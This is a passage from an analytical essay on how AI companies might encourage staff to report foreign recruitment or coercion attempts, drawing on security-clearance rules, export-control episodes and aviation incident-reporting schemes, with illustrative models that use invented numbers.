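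When officials learn something worrying about a clearance holder, they ask whether she volunteered it and answered questions truthfully and completely. They consider whether to suspend her clearance until they decide. They can leave the clearance in place, add a warning, attach conditions such as monitoring or restricted access, or revoke it. If they revoke it, she can have the decision reviewed.

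Officials therefore give credit for the report but still decide separately how much risk remains. SEAD 4 requires them to resolve any doubt in favour of national security, and it creates no right that an employee can enforce in court. They must also consider how likely the employee is to have to choose between someone abroad and the United States. The engineer with the brother could get full credit for reporting and still lose her clearance, because her prompt report has not made that choice any less likely.

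An AI company can promise not to dismiss a reporter even if she loses access. Many government contractors can't offer much work to someone without a clearance, but an AI company usually has plenty of work that doesn't involve model weights.

### Blackmail and threats to relatives

Reporting protects an employee from some threats much better than others. It defeats a threat to expose her to her employer, provided the company keeps its promise not to dismiss her. But it won't stop a recruiter who threatens to send her husband photographs of her affair.

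A threat to her brother doesn't depend on a secret at all. Officials can close his business whether or not her employer knows about them. In a simple model, she gives in if

$$(p_{\text{refuse}} - p_{\text{comply}})\,T > C$$

where $T$ is the harm they threaten, $p_{\text{refuse}}$ is the chance that they inflict it if she refuses, $p_{\text{comply}}$ is the chance that they inflict it even if she helps them, and $C$ is the expected cost to her of helping.

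Suppose, with invented numbers, that the harm to her brother would be 200 units, and the chance of it is 50 per cent if she refuses to help the officials and 20 per cent if she complies. Complying spares him an expected 60 units of harm, so if the downside to her of helping is 40 units, she gives in. If she reports the visit and the company starts supervising her, the officials' other options don't change, but she would probably get caught if she copied anything. If that raises the downside of helping to 90 units, she refuses.

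The company is safer, but the expected harm to her brother has risen from 40 units to 100. She can probably work this out before she reports. The company therefore owes her practical help, such as a lawyer in her brother's country or an introduction to a government agency that deals with such threats, though neither may be able to do much.

Losing access could sometimes help her brother, because officials gain little by threatening him if they believe she can no longer reach the files. But they may punish him anyway as a warning to others, or tell her to introduce them to a colleague who still has access. They could also infer from a sudden change in her job that she reported the visit. A transfer with an ordinary explanation, such as a new project, is safer than a suspension. The company should ask which she would prefer, since she knows her family's situation better than anyone on the security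 team.

### Losing access because of nationality

Foreign employees at AI companies have recently seen that they can lose access even if no one has approached them and they have reported nothing. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, in the United States or abroad, access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone outside the company and barred its own foreign staff from using them. Its less powerful models stayed available (Fortune, 2026). According to DW, the order could reach employees from allied countries such as Canada and the United Kingdom.

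The department lifted the controls on 30 June after negotiations, but only for those two models. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* warns that the government could impose the same controls on future models from any company. It cites a report in The Information that officials had earlier floated barring foreign employees from frontier models altogether.

The order probably made foreign engineers less willing to report an approach, although nobody seems to have measured this. An engineer from China may already feel that her access depends on how officials view her nationality. If she reports that someone from the Chinese government has contacted her family, she gives her employer a record linking her to that government, and she can't be sure who will read it during the next dispute over export controls.

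The Just Security article argues for vetting people according to what they can reach instead of excluding them by nationality. Its starting point is the technology control plan, a set of written rules that defence contractors and chip makers already use to decide who can see controlled technology. The authors would divide AI staff roughly as follows:

- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists.
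- People who query unreleased models, or test them for dangerous chemical, biological or cyber abilities, would also face questions about their ties to certain countries. These would cover regular travel, business interests and continuing contact with a government's agents.
- The few who could move raw model weights or disable a model's safeguards would go through something like SEAD 4, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous checks.

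The paper cites a similar approach in US arms-export rules, under which some transfers depend on an employee's ties to certain countries instead of nationality alone. It also notes that roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, so a ban would be very damaging. It acknowledges that some exclusions would remain, because arms-export officials normally refuse licences for Chinese nationals and companies might have to keep those employees out of certain weapons-related tests.

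This is a better basis for access than nationality, but the article gives precedents for graded vetting and no figures on how many leaks it prevents. It deals mainly with ties people have before they get access, and much less with how to treat an employee who reports a new threat. Under a ties-based review, "continuing contact" with a foreign government's agents is a warning sign, even when the agents started it and the employee reported it. A company that adopts graded vetting should copy the part of SEAD 4 that gives credit for prompt reporting. Otherwise, each honest report could make the employee look like a greater security risk at her next review.

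Access tiers would make it easier to respond proportionately to a report. A company with only one level of access has to choose between leaving the engineer who reported with full access and locking her out. If it has three levels, it can move her down one for a few weeks.

### Four responses to a report

A company has four main options after a report. The time limits below are suggestions that nobody has tested on AI staff.

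| Response | When it fits | Who decides | How long | Review | Effect on the next person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | A stranger sent a message and she didn't reply | The security officer who takes the report | Until new facts emerge | None needed | Makes reporting easy, especially if the company promises this in advance |
| Supervised access | She revealed something small, or someone is pressing her family and she doesn't handle the most sensitive files | The head of security | 30 days, renewable once | A second reviewer checks any renewal | Discourages people slightly if colleagues can see it |
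| Temporary reassignment on full pay | The threat is active and she can reach model weights | A panel from security and research, plus someone she chooses | 90 days, ending automatically unless the panel renews it | Appeal to an executive outside security | Depends on whether earlier reporters got their jobs back |
| Removal from sensitive work | She lied or kept helping the recruiter, or the threat is lasting and supervision can't contain it | A senior executive, on the panel's advice | Open-ended, with a fresh look every year | Written reasons and a full appeal | Frightens people unless they can see that it is rare after an honest report |

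**Supervision** might mean that a colleague has to approve any copying of model weights by the engineer and that security reads her access logs more closely. The Just Security article recommends that AI companies log what staff type into internal models and what the models return. If the company logs everyone, security can look more closely at one engineer's logs without singling her out. Her manager may need to know that an approval rule applies to her, but not why.

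A reporter who is reassigned on "full pay" can still lose money if that means salary alone. Engineers at AI companies often earn much of their money from shares and bonuses, so the company should protect those as well, and tell whoever writes her performance review not to count the months away from her usual work against her. It could also rotate staff between projects routinely, so that colleagues, or a recruiter, can't infer from a move that somebody has made a report.

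Different people should make the decisions about access and discipline. If the same manager makes both, an engineer who reported an approach can't tell whether he moved her for security reasons or because he was angry. The company also can't restore some kinds of access on its own, since export-control officials or a clearance agency may make their own judgment.

### The temptation to remove everyone who reports

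Removing the engineer nearly always looks like the safest choice once she has reported, because the manager can see the risk she poses but not the people who are staying silent. Suppose 20 engineers are under foreign pressure, and 4 of them come forward if the company removes everyone who reports, compared with 14 if it supervises them instead. Each silent engineer has a 10 per cent chance of leaking something serious in a year, each supervised engineer has a 2 per cent chance, and removed engineers can't leak.

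With removal, 16 silent engineers produce an expected 1.6 leaks. With supervision, the 6 who stay silent produce 0.6 and the 14 who report produce 0.28, for a total of 0.88. More generally, supervision leads to fewer leaks if

$$\frac{s}{u} < 1 - \frac{R_{\text{remove}}}{R_{\text{supervise}}}$$

where $s$ and $u$ are the chances that a supervised and an unreported engineer will leak, and each $R$ is the share of engineers who report under that policy. Here the right-hand side is about 0.71, so supervision wins as long as it cuts the risk from each reporter by at least 29 per cent.

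The result depends heavily on how much the policy affects reporting. If 12 engineers would come forward despite expecting removal, the removal policy would lead to only 0.8 leaks and narrowly beat supervision. No company has published figures like these. The surveys of pilots suggest that fear of losing work keeps many people quiet, but they can't show how many engineers would report under each policy.

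The formula leaves out the value of the files because the silent engineers can reach the same model weights. More valuable weights make both policies more dangerous in the same proportion, so their value doesn't justify removing the reporter. A manager does have a personal reason to prefer removal. If a supervised engineer leaks, everyone will know that the manager was warned, whereas nobody will blame him for a leak by a colleague who never reported. The company should therefore set its rules before it receives a report and make the manager explain in writing any decision harsher than those rules.

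Restrictions deter people most in the mildest cases. In the running example, which uses invented numbers, the engineer who made the small disclosure expected 30 units of harm from staying silent. With a broad promise on discipline, she would expect 3 units of harm from reporting, plus any harm from losing access. If she were sure to lose access temporarily and counted that as 10 units, the total would be 13 and reporting would still be the better choice. If she expected a 50 per cent chance of permanent removal and counted removal as 60 units, the total would be 33 and she would stay silent.

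An engineer who has just deleted a strange LinkedIn message has little reason to report it. If she would lose 1 unit by staying silent, a 20 per cent chance of losing 10 by reporting is enough to stop her, because her expected loss from reporting is 2. The company should promise in advance that reporting a message she didn't answer will not affect her access.

An employee who has passed files for months will lose his access under almost any policy, but perhaps not on the day he reports. If he and his lawyer agree to help investigators, the government may want the recruiter to think nothing has changed. The company could replace the real files with harmless ones and leave his account looking normal while it and the government decide how long to keep up the pretence.

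## Requiring reports or inviting them

An engineer who fears losing her access may decide not to report a foreign approach. Her employer could make reporting compulsory and discipline her if it learns she kept quiet. Or it could make reporting voluntary and rely on its promises to persuade her.

Even without punishment, a duty to report gives staff a polite excuse. When a new acquaintance suggests a second lunch and asks an engineer what she is working on, she can say that she would have to report it. If the acquaintance is a recruiter, he will probably look for someone easier. A duty also makes it easier to mention a colleague's odd new friend, because following a rule feels less like making an accusation.

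As a threat, a duty is surprisingly weak. In the running example with invented numbers, the engineer who made the small disclosure was 5 units better off staying silent, until a promise on dismissal made reporting 15 units better than silence. Suppose the company makes no promise and instead adds a penalty $F$ for hiding a contact. She sees a 10 per cent chance of discovery, so reporting is now better than silence by

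$$0.1F - 5$$

To match the promise, $F$ would have to be 200, twice the harm of losing her job. No employer can impose that, and she probably expects to lose her job anyway if someone discovers what she hid.

A duty to report can also trap people who hesitate. If an engineer has to report within a week and waits a month, she has broken a second rule, and the recruiter can threaten to reveal that too. The 10-day limit on the waiver suggested earlier carries a milder form of this risk, because missing it means losing a promise of leniency but isn't a new offence. A company that imposes a duty should therefore punish people only if they never report, not if they report late.

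### Aviation does both

In the United States, aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls. Reporting to ASRS is voluntary. This split makes sense because a burnt engine is hard to hide, so regulators can catch an operator who doesn't report it, whereas if a pilot mishears a clearance, nobody else may ever learn of it.

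Britain started a compulsory reporting scheme in 1976, the year ASRS opened, according to *NASA ASRS at 40 and the Continued Challenge of Timeliness*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance. Britain also has a confidential programme, CHIRP, for reports about human factors.

The European Union combined the two approaches in Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and some other staff must report listed types of event that may pose a significant risk to safety. They must report within 72 hours of becoming aware of the event, and their organisation then has another 72 hours to tell the national authority. Organisations must also run a voluntary channel for everything else.

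The regulation protects people who report, whether or not they had to. An employer can't penalise the person who wrote a report, or staff named in it, on the basis of that report. Governments must not bring proceedings over inadvertent violations they learned about only from a report, although national criminal law can override this. The protection doesn't cover wilful misconduct, or a severe disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility. Each organisation must consult staff representatives before it writes its own just culture rules, and employees can complain to a designated national body if their employer breaks them.

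A company can therefore compel reports and protect the people who make them. The EU even protects colleagues named in a report, which the FAA's waiver stopped doing in 1979. An AI company that makes reporting compulsory should offer at least as much protection as it would under a voluntary scheme, because its staff can no longer choose to keep quiet.

### Billings's case against compulsion

Charles Billings, a member of the original ASRS team at NASA, opposed mandatory reporting. In a 1998 paper on incident reporting in medicine, he accepted that people underreport but was "not at all sure that that is the critical problem". He thought organisations often already had the information they needed but lacked agreement on how strong a signal had to be before somebody acted on it, so he asked how many reports would be enough.

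Past accidents lend him some support. United knew about the confusing approach to Dulles six weeks before the TWA crash. Aerossurance also describes two incidents, the first in 1972, that showed a Boeing 747 could take off with its leading-edge flaps retracted. A similar fatal accident followed.

Requiring reports can make the problem worse by giving analysts too many to read. Suzette Woodward, a patient safety specialist quoted by Aerossurance, says healthcare's "catch all approach" produces so many reports that most of the information is worthless by the time an analyst sees it. Such a delay would matter a great deal if an engineer reported that a friend wanted a document by Friday.

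But Billings was writing about hazards that many people encounter. If $n$ people meet the same hazard and each has a chance $r$ of reporting it, the chance that at least one of them does so is

$$1 - (1 - r)^n$$

If each pilot who hears a confusing clearance has only a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, and 50 pilots hear it, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one will report it. The regulator will probably learn of the problem even though most pilots stay silent. At the same rate, a recruiter who writes to five engineers has a 23 per cent chance of being reported, and one who befriends a single engineer has a 5 per cent chance. Underreporting is therefore the critical problem for the approaches that matter most, because a company can't rely on someone else to report them.

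This is a good reason to want a higher reporting rate, but it doesn't show that a duty to report would produce one. A duty will probably get people to report who otherwise couldn't be bothered. It will have much less effect on frightened people, because they have more to lose by reporting and the company is unlikely to catch them if they don't.

### The duty on clearance holders and contractors

The US government already requires some people to report foreign approaches. Security Executive Agent Directive 3 (SEAD 3) took effect in June 2017 and covers people who have access to classified information or hold a sensitive position, according to ODNI's *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*, a briefing from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. A rule in the Federal Register (2020) applied it to all defence contractor staff with clearances. They have to report several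 kinds of thing:

- **Contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence service.** NRC's *Required Reporting for Clearance Holders*, guidance from the US nuclear regulator, tells staff to give the service involved, the names, the dates and the nature of the contact.
- **Close ties to foreign nationals.** These include any continuing association based on "affection, personal obligation or intimate contact", as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in Crowell's *Attention Security Managers and FSOs*. Contacts in which someone shares personal information also count.
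- **Private foreign travel**, normally before the trip.
- **Worrying behaviour by other people** who hold clearances.

According to Jones, in *The Exact Reporting Threshold for a Foreign Contact Under SEAD 3*, the directive tells people only to report foreign contacts "as soon as possible". Many clearance holders believe they have five business days, but Jones says that limit applies only to changes in travel plans. The vague deadline suits reports of foreign approaches, since targets often can't say what day they began to suspect a friend. It also gives a nervous employee no date after which she is clearly in breach, although a strict official could decide she waited too long.

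The *Reporting requirements* for defence contractors in the Code of Federal Regulations (32 CFR Part 117) separately oblige the firm to tell its supervising agency about suspicious contacts with cleared employees. These include attempts by anyone, "regardless of nationality", to draw information out of an employee, and any contact suggesting that a foreign intelligence service may be targeting the employee. If the firm learns of actual, probable or possible espionage at one of its sites, it must promptly send the FBI a written report, even if it phones first.

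These rules give the employee little of the protection a pilot gets by reporting to NASA. They don't bar the use of a report against the person who made it, and they don't waive sanctions. The firm must pass on adverse information about its cleared staff, though not rumours. If someone loses or leaks classified information, the final report must give the name and social security number of whoever was mainly responsible, along with any disciplinary action. Firms must also have a graduated scale of discipline, and their reports must say whether the person acted deliberately, negligently or as part of a pattern of carelessness. The clearest legal protection here is for the employer, because courts have protected firms from employees' defamation claims over reports the firms are required to make.

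The Federal Register notice says the activities people must report about themselves "may adversely impact" their eligibility for access, although under SEAD 4 officials can give credit for prompt reporting.

### What the counts show

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) collects the contractors' suspicious contact reports and publishes annual totals. The 2016 figure below comes from *Targeting U.S. Technologies* (2017), by DCSA's predecessor, the Defense Security Service. HSToday gives the total for 2021, GovConExec the total for 2022, and IANS the totals for the last two years.

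| Fiscal year | Suspicious contact reports | Incidents the agency identified |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | More than 46,000 | |
| 2021 | Nearly 24,000 | |
| 2022 | More than 26,000 | |
| 2024 | About 32,000 | More than 2,700 |
| 2025 | More than 22,000 | About 2,900 |

DCSA oversees about 13,000 facilities, according to ALXnow's *Federal security chief warns of rising threats at Alexandria conference* (2025). These facilities therefore filed an average of about 2.5 reports each in fiscal 2024. For every 100 reports, the agency identified about 8 incidents, meaning cases where it concluded that a foreign entity was seeking sensitive information or technology.

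The second rate depends heavily on where officials set the bar. DCSA's director told the Alexandria conference that 3,000 to 4,000 of the 32,000 reports were serious, which is 9 to 13 per cent. Another official, quoted in Air University's *Agency protects DOD classified work from adversaries*, said the agency gets 30,000 suspicious contacts a year and narrows them to 4,000 or 5,000 credible reports, or 13 to 17 per cent. A low rate isn't a sign of failure, because if contractors reported only what they were sure about, the rate would look high but the agency would miss most of the early warnings.

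Neither rate shows how many approaches went unreported. There were about 5,400 attempts in fiscal 2024 if contractors noticed and reported half of them, and about 27,000 if they noticed and reported a tenth. An average of 2.5 reports per facility could also mean that a few large firms file hundreds and many small ones file none.

Reports fell by about 31 per cent in fiscal 2025, while incidents rose by about 7 per cent, so incidents per 100 reports rose from about 8 to 13. If each incident came from one report, the number of reports that analysts set aside fell from about 29,300 to 19,100, which accounts for the whole decline. Contractors may have stopped forwarding obvious junk, or the agency may have changed what it counts. Contractors may also have become less diligent, in which case some real approaches went unreported too.

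The rise in incidents doesn't prove that approaches increased either. Suppose foreign entities made 10,000 attempts in 2024 and contractors caught 27 per cent of them, then made 8,000 in 2025 and contractors caught 36 per cent. Incidents would rise from 2,700 to 2,880 even though attempts had fallen by a fifth. An AI company that starts its own scheme will face the same difficulty, so its managers should be careful about treating a year with few reports as good news.

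Many of the approaches in these figures were easy to report. DCSA (2026) reports that résumés sent to contractors made up 28 per cent of the attempts in its report on fiscal 2024, ahead of attempts to exploit experts, for example through paid consultations, at 21 per cent. A recruitment manager who forwards a strange résumé has done nothing wrong and has no reason to fear reporting it. The large totals therefore show that a duty to report can produce many easy reports, but they are poor evidence that it gets an entangled employee to come forward. In January 2026, DCSA supplemented the duty with an awareness campaign and urged firms to encourage employees to file reports.

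Enforcement is also limited. DCSA carried out just over 4,600 security reviews in fiscal 2025, according to GAO, the auditing arm of Congress. That is about one for every three facilities. An inspector can check whether a firm has a reporting procedure, but will rarely find out about a foreign contact that nobody reported.

### A duty for AI staff

Most AI staff hold no clearance, so a duty to report would have to come from their employment contracts. It would be weaker than SEAD 3 because the employer's worst penalty is usually dismissal, and a dismissed engineer can often join a rival, whereas a defence engineer who loses her clearance may be unable to work anywhere in her field. Unreported approaches are also no easier for a private company to detect. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it uses insider-risk monitoring, according to Constantin, but monitoring work accounts can't detect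 an approach made in conversation over dinner.

Copying SEAD 3's rule on close foreign ties would be a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 4,000 staff. A quarter of them grew up abroad and have five close ties each to foreign nationals overseas, while the other 3,000 have 600 such ties between them. Staff would have to declare 5,600 ties, nearly all of them to relatives and old classmates, and 89 per cent of the declarations would come from the quarter who grew up abroad.

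The engineers who grew up abroad would conclude that the company suspects them, and they are the people it most needs to hear from if officials visit a relative. The declarations would also create a file that a foreign intelligence service would like to steal. In the United States, the company might face claims of national-origin discrimination. Many leading AI researchers come from abroad, so the imbalance could affect far more than a quarter of a real research team.

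The contractor rule is a better model because it applies to what a person does, regardless of nationality. Under it, a woman from California who asks for a confidential document is a suspicious contact, but an engineer's aunt in Chengdu who asks about his health is not.

### A narrow duty and a wide invitation

An AI company could require reports of a few events that an employee can recognise without guessing anyone's motives, and invite reports of everything else. The duty might cover three events:

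1. She agrees to do paid outside work related to her field. She reports this before she starts.
2. Someone with no right to it asks her for a confidential document, a file or access to a system.
3. Someone offers her money, a gift or a favour in return for confidential information.

The rule on outside work would do the most good because it applies while a researcher has nothing to hide. The researcher whose consulting work gradually changed would have to name her client before writing her first report for it, and security could check whether the firm exists. She would also find it easier to go back to security when the client's questions became strange.

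The rule on requests should leave out casual questions. Engineers at conferences ask one another about unreleased work all the time, and if a company made them report every such question, everybody would soon break the rule. Employees would see that the company wasn't enforcing it and ignore it, as Marx warned about unenforced rules in hospitals. A request for a document is rarer and easier to remember. For the engineer who revealed the size of a model, such a request also comes while reporting can still prevent serious harm.

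| | Narrow duty | General invitation |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A listed event | Anything that feels wrong |
| What it gives the employee | An excuse to refuse, and a clear rule | Freedom to ask for advice early |
| What it costs her to stay silent | Possible discipline | No penalty for silence |
| Where it works best | Outside work and direct requests | Odd messages and pressure on relatives |
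| Main weakness | Recruiters can learn the list and avoid it | People who are busy or afraid may ignore it |

A recruiter who knows the list could ask for opinions instead of documents and offer friendship instead of money. This is partly why the company needs to invite reports, and it shouldn't let anyone assume a contact is harmless because no listed event has occurred.

Reporting pressure on relatives should stay voluntary, even though the company badly wants to know about it. If officials have told an engineer that her brother will suffer if she talks, a threat from her employer is unlikely to outweigh theirs and would only leave her threatened by both.

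A duty to report adds almost nothing for an employee who has been passing files for months, because his contract already forbids passing them.

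## Winning trust and keeping it

An invitation to report works only if employees believe the promises that come with it. Pilots and controllers might believe such promises for at least five reasons: the law protects them, the receiver can't punish them, their own representatives help make the decisions, they can see the receiver using their reports, or the scheme has kept its promises for years. Successful schemes tend to have several of these features, which makes it hard to tell which ones matter. The best evidence comes from times when the rules changed and reporting then rose or fell.

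### Four years of immunity for near misses

By 1968 the FAA had been inviting pilots to report near collisions for almost a decade, but it believed that many kept quiet, or left out anything useful, because they feared enforcement. In its circular *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968), the FAA announced a one-year study and said it would take no action against anyone involved in a reported near collision, even if its own investigation found a violation.

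The FAA's own papers show that this immunity lasted four years, although witnesses cited by Eisenbraun testified that the agency withdrew it after about a year. The FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969) extended it to the end of 1971 so that the agency could measure whether the changes it made after the first year were working. A later circular with the same title, *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972), confirmed that the immunity had ended, though the FAA still wanted reports and said its response to them would be corrective, not disciplinary. The circulars contain no counts that could confirm the same witnesses' claim that reports dried up once the immunity ended.

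Four years of full immunity do not appear to have made pilots trust the FAA. According to Eisenbraun, contributors to the study believed that the agency hadn't shared the data with them and had manipulated or omitted some of it. They objected to how the FAA used the reports, not to punishment. Similar worries led most aviation organisations to oppose the FAA's 1975 programme, which reportedly received no reports in six months.

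In 1976 the FAA brought in NASA and also asked the main pilots' and controllers' organisations for their support. The organisations agreed to recommend ASRS to their members after the FAA agreed to keep airline names and aircraft makes and models out of the database. The designers had expected about 2,000 reports a year, but NASA received more than 5,000.

### How Denmark lost half its reports and won them back

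In Denmark, reporters lost their confidentiality several years before they got new legal protection, so the two changes can be studied separately. According to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by an official at the Danish aviation regulator, the country's freedom of information law forced the regulator to reveal the contents of its reports in 1997. Airlines complained, and accident investigators stopped giving the regulator supplementary information. By 1998 it was receiving half as many reports as in 1996. Christensen mentions no change in how Denmark punished pilots during those years, so the loss of confidentiality probably caused most of the fall.

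In 2001 the Danish parliament unanimously changed the law to make reporting compulsory and to ban the authorities from disclosing reports or prosecuting people on the basis of what they had reported. An official who breaks the secrecy rule commits an offence, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*.

Denmark's aviation regulator received 3,617 reports in 2002, the first full year of its new reporting system, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). About 69 per cent concerned flight operations. Pilots had filed such reports under the old system too, but the number rose by more than 75 per cent. Another 24 per cent concerned air traffic control, and many of these described types of event that nobody had reported before.

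The change was larger for controllers than for pilots, whose increase may have been mostly a recovery from an earlier fall. If pilots were still filing at half the 1996 rate just before the law changed, a 75 per cent rise would have brought them back to only 88 per cent of that rate. This comparison is rough because Christensen counts all reports and the 2003 paper doesn't name its base year.

Denmark credits the improvement to the duty to report and the two protections together, and its figures can't separate the effect of the duty from that of the protections. They do show that a regulator can receive plenty of reports directly if the law limits what it can do with them.

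Reporting then levelled off. The regulator received about 300 reports a month in 2002 and averaged 308 a month from 2001 to early 2007. In 2004 it added analysis and news of its own actions to an annual report that had mostly contained statistics. This doesn't seem to have increased reporting, but it may have kept people from losing interest.

When reports in 2002 pointed to a risk of aircraft straying onto runways, the regulator responded that autumn with a campaign about the problem. Recorded cases involving private pilots rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 by 2006. The rise came just after the campaign, so pilots had probably become better at noticing and reporting such cases.

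Prosecutors can also damage trust. In the Netherlands, police prosecuted three air traffic controllers in 2000 over a 1998 runway incident at Schiphol airport. FlightGlobal cites what happened to incident reporting there afterwards as evidence that harsh punishment teaches aviation staff to avoid drawing attention to themselves.

### What happened when unions joined and left

The in-house scheme that the FAA and the controllers' unions introduced after 2008 brought in more reports, and ASRS officials thought controllers' reports had become more candid and detailed, according to Flight Safety Foundation. The increase therefore doesn't seem to have come from thin reports that were quick to file. The unions' involvement may explain the improvement, but the new scheme's protections and publicity may also have contributed.

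Reporting programmes can also lose pilots' trust. Delta's pilots stopped taking part in their Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) in 2006, and the programmes for pilots at American Airlines, Comair and US Airways lapsed in late 2008. In each case, the airline and the union disagreed about whether managers had treated pilots fairly after they reported, according to AeroSafety World. At American, the union accused the airline of using the programme to discipline captains for inadvertent lapses. "We will not accept any process that labels our pilots as reckless", it said, according to NBC DFW.

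In its guidance at the time, the FAA told airlines not to use information from ASAP reports to discipline anyone, except in the "Big Five" cases. American's programme was a model for other airlines. The dispute remained unresolved despite the guidance and a 14-year record.

Nobody seems to have published how many reports the four airlines lost. Pilots could still report to NASA, but their own airlines no longer received their reports through ASAP. At Delta this lasted more than two years. In January 2009 Delta and its pilots agreed to restore the programme with terms similar to those at Northwest, which Delta had just bought.

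Union leaders decided to let the programmes lapse, and they may have wanted leverage in other disputes, so the lapses don't prove that individual pilots had become afraid to report. The FAA's acting head, Robert Sturgell, urged both sides to "separate safety from labor issues". In January 2009, while its pilots' programme was still suspended, American launched one for more than 18,000 flight attendants, so its problem with the pilots didn't stop another group from joining.

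The disputes could end whole programmes because the FAA required the airline, the union and its own officials to renew each programme every two years. William Voss, the head of the Flight Safety Foundation, thought this made ASAP "far too fragile". A manager at American said the problems probably wouldn't have arisen without the rule. Rory Kay, safety chairman of the Air Line Pilots Association, wanted to keep some form of renewal. He argued that these programmes depend on trust between particular people, so when those people change, their successors have to build it again.

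Kay's argument is persuasive because a union that can't leave a program has little power to make an airline keep its word. Comair's mechanics joined an ASAP in 2008, spent months complaining to the airline and the FAA about how it was run, and withdrew in 2010. AIN's *Comair Mechanics Pull Out of FAA Safety Program* (2010) quotes their union's president as saying they no longer had "any faith" that anyone would run it according to the regulations.

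Hospitals have more often tried to win trust through policy alone. Many American hospitals have adopted just culture policies. But a federal survey has asked staff for about two decades whether their mistakes are held against them, and this has usually been one of the weakest parts of hospital culture it measures. The survey can't show what would have happened without the policies. Still, a nurse deciding whether to admit a mistake probably learns more about whether it's safe to do so from what happened to the last colleague who did than from the policy. At Mersey Care, where managers changed what happened to staff after incidents, survey results improved.

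### Why a falling count is hard to read

Recent American figures show that the number of reports can be an unreliable measure of trust, though people who run reporting schemes often use it as one.

The part of the US Air Force that flies transport and refuelling aircraft runs its own Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). It received 688 reports in fiscal 2024 but only 483 in the first 11 months of fiscal 2025. Staff projected 543 for the full year, 21 per cent fewer than the year before, according to *Why Are Aviation Safety Action Program Submissions Declining?* in The Mobility Forum, an Air Force safety magazine. Even that projection assumed 60 reports in the last month, above the average of 44 a month until then.

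The article offers three possible reasons for the fall in reports: crews may have flown less, they may not see the point of the programme, or they may be tired of paperwork after a flight. Nobody knows which is right, according to the article. It also describes two common misunderstandings, that an event has to be dramatic to be "ASAP worthy" and that only the aircraft's commander can write a report. Fear of punishment isn't among the three reasons, although the article's main remedy is a stronger just culture. The staff could test some of these explanations. If crews simply flew less, reports per flying hour would have stayed the same. If crews had become afraid, reports of their own mistakes would probably have fallen faster than reports of faulty equipment.

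Charter operators saw a similar fall. The *2025 ASAP Mid-Year Safety Review* (2025) shows that monthly reports to the Air Charter Safety Foundation's ASAP dropped from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The foundation suggests seasonal effects, safer flying, better training and lower participation as possible causes. Recorded violations fell from six in January to none in June, which could mean that pilots broke fewer rules or that they had become afraid to report breaking them.

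A rise in reports can also be misleading. Walsh reports in *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* that NASA expected more than 100,000 ASRS reports in 2023, 52 per cent more than in 2020, and called this a sign of a healthy safety culture. But airlines flew far less during the pandemic in 2020, so much of the increase probably came from traffic returning to normal.

In an earlier case, the number of near misses the FAA recorded rose from 1,895 to 4,394 in the year ending in September 2012. By then, controllers could report near misses without fear of punishment, but some facilities had begun to detect them automatically. The FAA said flying hadn't become more dangerous and pointed out that a smaller share of the incidents were high-risk. Government auditors doubted that the changes in reporting explained the whole increase, according to AVweb's *Sharp Increase In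 Reported Near Misses*.

Even a steady number of reports can mislead managers. The Civil Aeronautics Board, another federal agency, ended an early near-miss reporting scheme because three years of reports had become so predictable that more would only repeat them, according to an FAA notice. That made some sense for a statistical study, but it would be a bad reason to stop asking staff about foreign approaches, because the tenth engineer approached by the same fake consultant needs help as much as the first.

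### Which of the five causes matter most

The evidence is strongest for legally protected confidentiality and for giving staff representatives a real say. It is weaker for having an independent party receive reports and for visibly using them, and weakest for a long track record.

| Case | Legal protection | Independent receiver | Staff representatives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA near-miss study, 1968 | Full immunity | No | Role unclear | Contributors came to distrust the FAA |
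| FAA programme, 1975 | Limited immunity | No | Mostly opposed it | Reportedly no reports in six months |
| ASRS, 1976 | Immunity and secrecy | Yes | Recommended it to members | More than twice as many reports as expected |
| Denmark, 1997 | Lost secrecy | No | Role unclear | Reports halved |
| Denmark, 2001 | Secrecy and a ban on prosecution | No | Role unclear | Pilots' reports rose by over 75 per cent |
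| US controllers, after 2008 | Leniency | No | Helped write the terms | Share of ASRS reports rose from 1 to 10 per cent |
| American Airlines, 2008 | Leniency, but the union said managers ignored it | No | Withdrew | Programme lapsed after 14 years |

**Legal protection** seems necessary but not sufficient. All the schemes here that attracted many reports had some, but so did the FAA's failed programme of 1975. Denmark's experience in 1997 suggests that people may care about secrecy as much as leniency. Secrecy probably matters even more to an engineer whose brother is under pressure, since she has broken no rule but would be in trouble if the wrong person read her report.

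**An independent receiver** helps most when people distrust the only alternative, as pilots distrusted the FAA. The best evidence is the change in 1976, but the pilots' and controllers' organisations gave their backing at the same time. Denmark and the American controllers did well without one, apparently because a statute limited what the receiver could do in Denmark and a union did the same for the controllers.

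Staff representatives were involved in two of the three successes, and their withdrawal ended programmes at four airlines. NASA's *ASRS*, written around 2002, attributes much of the system's acceptance to its advisory committee, whose members promoted it to their own unions and associations. NASA meets the committee twice a year and shows it any proposed change first. This is partly why the FAA's attempt to drop the waiver in 1979 caused such anger. The committee's chairman complained that the FAA had acted on its own.

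**Visible use** of reports has many supporters, but there is little direct evidence that it increases reporting. Reynard thought most people would stop reporting to ASRS if they saw no results. The anger after the 1968 study supports him, but fuller publication in Denmark had no obvious effect on the number of reports. Seeing results may do more to keep people reporting than to get them started. It should matter most for mild cases, because an engineer who deletes a strange message usually isn't afraid to report it and just needs to think that reporting it is worth two minutes.

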